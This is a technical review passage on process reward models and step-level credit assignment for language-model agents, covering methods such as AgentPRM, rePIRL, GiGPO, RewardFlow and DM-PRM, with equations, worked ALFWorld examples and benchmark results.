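A classifier that separates an expert from a learner may learn differences unrelated to how well they act. The PRM's input also includes the agent's reasoning, which an 8-billion-parameter expert probably phrases differently from a 3-billion-parameter learner, so the PRM could reward the phrasing. It must have learned more than that, because the agent completed many more games, but Choudhury doesn't measure how much of the score depends on phrasing.

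Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent this in single-answer reasoning problems. They count a learner's solution as positive if its final answer matches the expert's, so the learner's style appears in both positive and negative examples. They also damage some expert solutions and count those as negative, so the expert's style appears in both too.

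Their learned reward beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, when the best of three reward densities was chosen for each combination. Scoring only the end of the solution usually worked best. With one 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems, accuracy was 85.8% with an end-only reward, 70.1% with SFT, and 38.4% with a reward on every token. InversePRM is less exposed to this problem because it scores whole turns, but the result shows that denser rewards learned from demonstrations are not necessarily better.

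Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, also learn a PRM from expert solutions, in mathematics and programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 problems per subject. The PRM and the policy then trained in alternation, with the PRM maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[r_\phi(\tau)\right] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\exp(r_\phi(\tau))}{\pi_\theta(\tau)}\right]$$

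where $\tau$ is a whole solution and $\mathcal{D}$ is the expert's set. The first term raises the reward of the expert's solutions. The second lowers the reward of the policy's own, with most weight on those that the PRM rates highly but the policy seldom writes. Unlike InversePRM, rePIRL learns a reward for each token and leaves it to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to add up the consequences.

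Wu and colleagues found this kind of training unstable. They stabilized it by treating the policy's correct solutions as expert solutions, much as Fanconi and colleagues do. Without that step, the average mathematics score of their 3-billion-parameter model fell from 33.5% to 31.7%.

In the main experiments, the PRM's score was a small addition to the policy's reward for correct answers. The fair baseline is therefore training on correctness alone, which scored 31.7% in mathematics, 1.8 points lower than with the PRM. (The paper's text gives the gain as 2.8 points, but its results table doesn't support that.) Most of the 1.8 points comes from two extra problems solved on AIME, a competition with only 30. When Wu and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem, the lead shrank to 0.7 points. The gains in programming were larger, at 3.6 points for this model and 4.3 for a 4-billion-parameter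 one.

The experiments that leave correctness out of the policy's reward are closer to InversePRM's setting. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on PRM scores alone raised its accuracy on a 500-problem mathematics test by 13.6 points. A finished PRM also trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model about as well as a correctness check did, although the PRM had learned from solutions sorted by correctness. SFT on the expert's solutions lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 28.4% to 20.6%, which fits the weak SFT result in ALFWorld. Wu and colleagues leave agent tasks to future work.

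An agent with no success signal can't use the main safeguard in either paper, because it has no final answer to compare and no correctness check. One could still create negative examples from demonstrations by replacing an expert's command with a useless one and keeping the style of the reasoning.

### Better exploration for AgentPRM

Where a success signal does exist, demonstrations and other aids can still speed up AgentPRM. Choudhury reports that its first iteration was slow, taking more than 500 training steps before performance started to improve quickly and then levelled out at 73.9%, although he elsewhere describes the same stage as a 400-step run. The usual ways to make an agent explore, such as random actions or a higher sampling temperature, do little for tasks that need many turns of sensible reasoning. He tested two alternatives that change only the policy update and keep the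 same starting policy and PRM.

**Starting from an expert's states.** The policy update normally uses states from the policy's own rollouts, so a policy that rarely finds the mug gets little training on the steps that follow. Choudhury replaced half of these states with ones that the LEAP expert had visited, and success peaked at 82%. Researchers call this a reset distribution, because in most reinforcement learning it means restarting the environment from chosen states. Here the game doesn't have to restart, because the policy update only uses each state's text as a prompt.

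The theory behind this requires the training states to cover the ones that a good policy would visit. If $d^*(s)$ is how often the expert visits state $s$, and $\rho(s)$ is how often that state appears in training, then $d^*(s)/\rho(s)$ should never exceed some modest constant. (Choudhury's footnote inverts the ratio.) With half the states drawn from the expert, the ratio can't be greater than 2. Without the mixture it could be enormous, because the policy may reach some of the expert's states very rarely by itself.

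The result suggests that the PRM's scores in these states were good enough, even though it learned only from π0's rollouts. They might not be on a task where the starting policy almost never gets past the opening turns.

**Asking for varied strategies.** Prompting can also make a language model explore. Choudhury added a few lines to the prompt asking the agent to form a strategy, such as a guess about where the object might be, and act on it. The agent might guess in one response that the mug is on a shelf, where mugs are kept, and in another that someone left it in the sink. Online DPO then trains the agent on the two responses with the extra lines removed from the prompt, so that it learns to act this way without being asked.

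Success peaked at 84%, which is within the margin of error of the result with the expert's states. Choudhury calls this steered exploration and likens it to posterior sampling, in which an agent draws one plausible hypothesis about the world and acts as if it were true. Both 82% and 84% are peaks from single runs, so they slightly overstate the methods' performance, but the gain over 73.9% is 11 to 14 games. Steered exploration needs no expert and only a few lines of prompt, so it is the natural method to try first.

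### Steadier training with a reference policy

With few rollouts, instability is a bigger problem than slowness. In one run with 10,000 rollouts, the policy began at 64%, fell to 32% and then climbed back. Choudhury attributes the drop to noise in the PRM, which made the policy unlearn much of what it had learned from SFT. A good starting policy doesn't prevent this, because nothing in the PRM's targets preserves what that policy had learned.

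His remedy is process reward shaping, which mixes each target with the advantage of the same action under a reference policy $\mu$:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a), \qquad A^\mu(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V^\mu(s') - V^\mu(s)$$

The reference policy can be any existing agent that does moderately well. The method first trains a model of this policy's state value $V^\mu$ on the policy's past attempts, then computes the mixed targets. The rest of AgentPRM is unchanged. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary AgentPRM, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives a form of imitation learning.

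Suppose the agent is holding the cold mug, and a few unlucky rollouts have given the microwave a target of 0.3 and the cabinet 0.4. The reference policy has a state value of 0.5 now, 0.6 at the microwave and 0.4 at the cabinet. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the advantages are $0.95 \times 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.07$ for the microwave and $0.95 \times 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.12$ for the cabinet. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives mixed targets of 0.185 and 0.14, so the microwave, which is the right choice, now has the higher score. An advantage can be negative, so the mixed targets need rescaling to between 0 and 1 before the PRM trains on them.

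With $\alpha = 0.5$, success rose steadily for 700 steps and reached 82.0%, well above the reference policy's 65.0%. The extra stability required more data, because the value model had learned from 70,000 of the reference policy's attempts. A fairer test would have given plain AgentPRM the same total amount of data. Another of Choudhury's runs, with a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, also reached 82% before over-optimisation set in, so the evidence that shaping steadies training is stronger than the evidence that it raises peak success. Shaping makes most sense for someone who already has a large log of attempts by an older agent and can't collect many new ones. Hugging Face has a shaped PRM and what looks like the matching value model.

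Choudhury took the idea from mathematical reasoning, where *Rewarding Progress*, a 2024 paper by Setlur and colleagues, argues that the reward for a step should measure progress, meaning how much the step changes the chance of success. The reference policy's advantage is one such measure, but it is only as good as the reference policy. A reference policy that habitually searches the wrong places would give low scores to a better search.

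### Two proposals without results

Choudhury describes two further ideas but reports no experiments on either. One is to explore with post-hoc rationalisation, in which, as in LEAP, a model with privileged information writes reasons for good actions. That information might include how the attempt will end. Some of LEAP's reasons were poor training material, so Choudhury suggests generating a varied set and using the PRM to choose among them. For this to work, the PRM would have to give low scores to reasoning that relies on the hidden facts. Such reasoning misled the students of LEAP's least restricted teacher.

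The other approach is planning with a learned world model. The agent would learn from its rollouts to predict what each action leads to. It would then write out a complete plan, carry out only the first action, and plan again after seeing the result, as in model-predictive control. Reinforcement learning on outcomes would train the planning. This is attractive because imagined turns are much faster than real ones on a slow website or a robot. In ALFWorld, however, no model can predict what is in an unopened drawer, so the agent would have to plan around a guess.

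## Other ways to score an agent's steps

Choudhury uses his PRM mainly to train a policy, while Xi and colleagues built theirs mainly to guide an agent's search at test time. They also changed what the model learns and where its labels come from. Several methods from 2026 score an agent's steps without training a model to score them.

### Promise and progress

Promise is Xi and colleagues' name for the Q-value, the chance of eventual success after an action. Progress is the advantage, or how much the action changed that chance. If the environment responds predictably and gives no reward before the end, the value of a state equals the Q-value of the action that led to it. Progress is then the difference between two consecutive Q-values:

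$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The model outputs only one number per action, its promise. Progress matters only during training, as the second part of the loss:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_t - \hat{Q}_t\right)^2 + \beta\left[\left(M_t - M_{t-1}\right) - \left(\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1}\right)\right]^2$$

Here $M_t$ is the model's prediction for step $t$, $\hat{Q}_t$ is the label, and $\beta$ is the weight on the second part, set to 1 in the experiments.

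Suppose the model predicts 0.4 and then 0.5 for two consecutive steps, and the labels are 0.3 and 0.6. The promise part for the second step is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1^2 = 0.005$. The prediction rose by 0.1 and the label by 0.3, so the progress part is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the total is 0.045. (Xi and colleagues' pseudocode halves the progress part too, which gives 0.025.)

If the model had predicted 0.2 and 0.5, both 0.1 too low, the progress term would have been zero, because it penalises only errors that change from one step to the next. This is useful for choosing between actions, because the candidates in a state are still ranked correctly if they all have the same error.

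The formula for progress is less reliable when the agent can't predict how the environment will respond. If the agent opens a drawer and happens to find the mug, its chance of success jumps, and the formula attributes the jump to the agent's next action.

### Labels without extra rollouts

Monte Carlo labelling, as in Math-Shepherd, restarts the task from every step. In Xi and colleagues' version, an attempt with ten actions needs 160 further rollouts, sixteen for each action. Their own method runs sixteen complete attempts at each task without restarting partway through.

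Like ArCHer, it uses temporal-difference learning. The change in the model's prediction from one step to the next is called the residual, and at the last step the outcome $R$ takes the place of the prediction. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the residuals from the current step to the end, multiplying the weight by $\lambda$ for each step further ahead. Without discounting, the resulting label is a weighted average of the model's predictions and the outcome:

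$$\hat{Q}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^k M_{t+k} + \lambda^{T-t} R$$

where $T$ is the last step. Xi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95. If the model predicts 0.5 for one step and 0.7 for the next, and the action after that completes the task, the first step's label is $0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.95^2 \times 1 \approx 0.96$. If the last action fails instead, the label is 0.06. The outcome has 90% of the weight two steps before the end but only 46% fifteen steps before it. Labels for early steps therefore depend less on the luck of one attempt and more on the model's predictions, which may be wrong.

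Monte Carlo labelling used 1.9 times as many tokens as temporal-difference labelling on WebShop (a simulated online shop), 2.8 times as many on BabyAI (a grid world), and 1.5 times as many on mathematics problems. Temporal-difference labels also gave better results. On WebShop with the widest search, for example, the result was 76.0% with temporal-difference labels and 70.5% with Monte Carlo labels.

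However, the Monte Carlo baseline is crude. It uses Math-Shepherd's hard labels, which are 1 if any rollout succeeds, so a step with a 10% chance of success gets a 1 about 81% of the time, and a step with a 30% chance almost always does. Choudhury averages returns, which would give these steps labels near 0.1 and 0.3 without discounting. He also uses complete attempts and doesn't restart from each step, so the token saving doesn't apply to his method.

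### Beam search

The finished PRM is mainly used for beam search. In 8×8 beam search, the agent works on eight partial attempts at once. At each turn, the policy proposes eight actions for each attempt, the PRM scores all 64, and the agent keeps the best eight. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. The promise-only model labels every step of an attempt with that attempt's final outcome.

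| Task | SFT policy, no search | Outcome reward model | Promise-only model | Promise and progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (100 tasks) | 46.0% | 57.0% | 54.5% | 76.0% |
| TextCraft (97 tasks) | 29.8% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| BabyAI (90 tasks) | 67.4 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |

In TextCraft, agents craft items from Minecraft recipes. The BabyAI figures are average rewards, not success rates. The lead over the promise-only model is large on WebShop, 12 tasks on TextCraft, and negligible on BabyAI. The lead also depends on the policy. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model as the policy, the WebShop scores were 62.5% and 57.5%.

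The two PRMs differ in both their labels and their loss, so the table doesn't show how much the progress term contributes. When Xi and colleagues removed the term, performance fell with both beam search and Best-of-N. They report this result only in a plot, without exact figures.

Beam search needs an environment that the program can copy, or reset and replay, because each surviving branch has to continue from its own state. Zhang points out that giving the model an old transcript doesn't restore the environment. An agent also can't explore several branches if one of them takes an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email. Choudhury's Best-of-N avoids this problem.

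Xi and colleagues also used their PRM for reinforcement learning on BabyAI and TextCraft, and training was steadier and more effective than with the other reward models. But they rewarded the policy only with the PRM's score for the final step, so the PRM served as an outcome reward model. The experiment doesn't test whether the PRM's scores for earlier steps help a policy learn, as AgentPRM relies on them to do. No experiment compares the two methods directly, and the methods were not tested on any of the same benchmarks.

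### Step credit from repeated states

Much of the 2026 work on training agents builds on GRPO. It runs a group of attempts at the same task and gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, which is the attempt's outcome minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO needs no second model, but it doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones within an attempt. If every attempt fails, the agent learns nothing about the task.

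When several attempts in a group pass through the same state, GiGPO compares the discounted returns that followed each action there and adds the result to GRPO's advantage as step credit. This resembles AgentPRM's grouping of returns by state and action, but GiGPO uses the comparison directly instead of training a model on it. The step credit disappears when no state recurs, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

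GiGPO can also give a good action a low score because of a later mistake. *RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an abstract example that fits the mug task. One agent goes straight to the microwave with the mug and then fails. Another makes a detour to the sink, reaches the same microwave and succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.9, GiGPO gives the direct route a return of 0 and the detour 0.81, so it favours the detour.

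RewardFlow joins the attempts into a graph and scores each state by its shortest observed distance to success. The microwave is one step from success and scores 0.9, while the starting point and the sink are each two steps away and score 0.81. Each step earns the change in score, so going directly to the microwave earns 0.09 and going to the sink earns nothing. On ALFWorld's unseen rooms, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 80.5% with RewardFlow, 72.4% with GiGPO and 66.4% with GRPO.

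### Asking a general-purpose model

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, get step scores by asking for them. Their method, DM-PRM, uses a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. After each attempt, the model reads the log and estimates, for every step, the probability that it made progress towards completing the task. The step's credit is

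$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}$$

where $p$ is the model's answer and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps of all attempts at the same task. If the average answer is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.2, and opening the microwave gets 0.7, its credit is +2. On ALFWorld, this is added in full to the advantage from GRPO or another algorithm. It can separate useful steps from useless ones even when every attempt fails, as happened on 9 of the 16 tasks in the first round of training.

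Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with several algorithms and tested it in unseen rooms. GraphGPO is another method that builds a graph of recurring states.

| Training method | Source of step credit | Success in unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.8% |
| GRPO | None | 63.7% |
| GiGPO | Repeated states | 86.6% |
| GraphGPO | Graph of states | 88.3% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | Decision model | 92.9% |
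| GiGPO with DM-PRM | Both | 93.5% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | Both | 93.6% |

Fan and colleagues trained agents three times each with GRPO, GiGPO, and GRPO plus DM-PRM. GRPO did better with DM-PRM than without it every time. Fees for the decision model were less than $20 per run.

Nobody tuned the decision model for the task, but Fan and colleagues wrote a question for each environment. In the ALFWorld question, they explain that repeated moves and pointless returns don't count as progress. The log given to the decision model also includes whether the attempt succeeded, so the scores partly reflect the outcome. That is fine during training, but the same scorer couldn't guide an agent in the middle of a task, when the outcome isn't known yet. Fan and colleagues don't know what the decision model's training data contained, so the data may have included material about ALFWorld.

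These scores aren't directly comparable with Choudhury's 88.1% because Fan and colleagues allow 50 turns instead of 30, use a smaller model from a different family, and run 420 test episodes instead of 134 games. Such differences can change scores a lot. Feng and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with GiGPO, but with a 25-turn limit and fewer training steps, and it reached 46.9% in unseen rooms, 40 points below Fan and colleagues' figure.

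The results show that a small model can learn ALFWorld without demonstrations or a trained PRM. Fan and colleagues' policy started at 4.8%, whereas Choudhury's started at 64.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues used 19,200 training attempts in total, while Choudhury used at least 10,000 in each of three iterations.

### How good the scores have to be

Other off-the-shelf scorers have done worse. Feng and colleagues added step scores to GRPO on ALFWorld from three general-purpose models that weren't trained for the task. The best, Selene-8B, led to 48.4% success, compared with 50.0% for GRPO alone and 62.8% for RewardFlow. The 1.6-point gap between Selene-8B and GRPO alone could easily be chance, but the scorer clearly didn't give the boost that DM-PRM did. Fan and colleagues' decision model had a question written for the environment and access to the outcome, and either could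 explain the difference. Feng and colleagues' test is also weak evidence about AgentPRM, whose PRM learns from the agent's own attempts at the task.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained agents using exact Q-values in FrozenLake, a small grid game simple enough for a program to calculate them. Training on these values, or with GiGPO, kept success rates more stable when the agent had few turns. On a tool-calling benchmark without exact Q-values, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO when turns were limited.

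Zhu and colleagues also found a weakness in outcome-only training that good step scores might correct. They compared agents in the same FrozenLake states before and after GRPO training. The trained agent chose the better action in only 42.8% of states overall, but in 65.7% of states just after a mistake. Outcome training had made the agent better at recovering from errors but not at avoiding them, which is a problem when turns are limited or actions can't be undone.

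### When step rewards do harm

Step credit works badly without outcome credit. When Feng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with both step and outcome credit, it succeeded in 75.5% of tasks. It succeeded in 59.4% with outcome credit alone and only 7.0% with step credit alone.

It can also discourage the actions that finish a task. On WebShop, an untrained agent often selects the wrong options and buys the wrong product, so Fan and colleagues' decision model scored those steps low and searches high. Comparing all steps with one another would therefore have taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues instead compared each step only with others of the same type, such as purchases with purchases. They also reduced the weight of the step credit to 0.3. GRPO's success rate then rose from 59.1% to 72.2%.

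Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) saw a similar failure develop during training in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers, using one language model to score each turn and another to help judge the final edit. They either kept the weight on the turn scores at 0.5 for all 50 updates or kept it there for the first 20 and then reduced it to zero over the next ten.

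| Training | Overall score | Score on Fine Cut | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed step reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Decaying step reward | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the agent learned to keep inspecting footage and calling tools until it ran out of turns or tokens, because these actions earned good turn scores. Its step rewards kept rising while its outcome scores fell. This is over-optimisation, as in Choudhury's experiments, but here the harm came from overusing actions that were useful in moderation.

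Fine Cut, which covers sound and transitions, was the exception, in that even the fixed weight helped. It is the longest of the four tasks, and the untrained agent's attempts at it had the most even mix of good and bad turns, so a single outcome score would have been least informative there. The decaying weight scored highest overall, though its advantage over outcome-only training came mostly from Fine Cut. Zhao and colleagues chose when to start the decay after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, and the best time might differ for another task.

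Another remedy is to reward lasting changes instead of activity. In Chen and colleagues' method, a language model marks when each requirement of a task is met, broken or repaired, and the agent's reward is the change in its total credit. If an agent shopping for a particular lotion selects body wash, it loses the credit for product type and some of the credit for size and scent, which depend on product type, but keeps the credit for price. Checking the same requirement twice earns nothing. Breaking a requirement and then repairing it would also earn nothing overall, but Chen and colleagues usually cap the reward for each step, so the loss and gain cancel only approximately. Their method beat GiGPO by up to 10 points on ALFWorld with the same training budget.

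### Scores from ordinary post-training

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show that any model trained with reinforcement learning already contains step scores of a kind. Like AgentPRM's, the usual training objective has a KL penalty that ties the model to a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the ideal solution, an action's probability rises or falls according to its advantage, so comparing the two models' probabilities recovers that advantage:

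$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}$$

Oh and colleagues call this the progress advantage. In the cold-mug example, the agent initially chose the microwave 60% of the time and the cabinet 40%, and the ideal update with $\beta = 0.25$ changed this to about 92% and 8%. The formula gives the microwave a score of about 0.11 and the cabinet about −0.39. These scores differ by 0.5, exactly as much as the Q-values of 0.8 and 0.3.

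A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, so Oh and colleagues combined the token scores into a score for each step and then for the whole attempt. They used the attempt scores to choose the best of eight attempts on four benchmarks. With Qwen3.5-9B, the chosen attempts succeeded 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 54.7% for a random choice and 54.9% for the best trained reward model in the main comparison. Most of the gain came from WebShop and an airline customer-service task. On the other two benchmarks, the method did no better than a single attempt in which the model always output its most likely token.

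Oh and colleagues also report that the progress advantage beat the promise-and-progress AgentPRM on WebShop. They trained their own copy of that model on 8,000 attempts, following Xi and colleagues' recipe, so the result may not hold exactly for the original. They also picked the best way to combine token scores for each task, although a single fixed way still beat the other methods they tested.

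The method needs token probabilities from both the trained model and its reference, but developers rarely release the exact reference, so Oh and colleagues usually substituted the public base model. In a test on the puzzle game Sokoban, where they had the exact reference, scoring with it picked a successful attempt every time, while scoring with the base model improved on random choice by only 4.1 points. They used the scores in their experiments to choose and monitor attempts, not to train agents.
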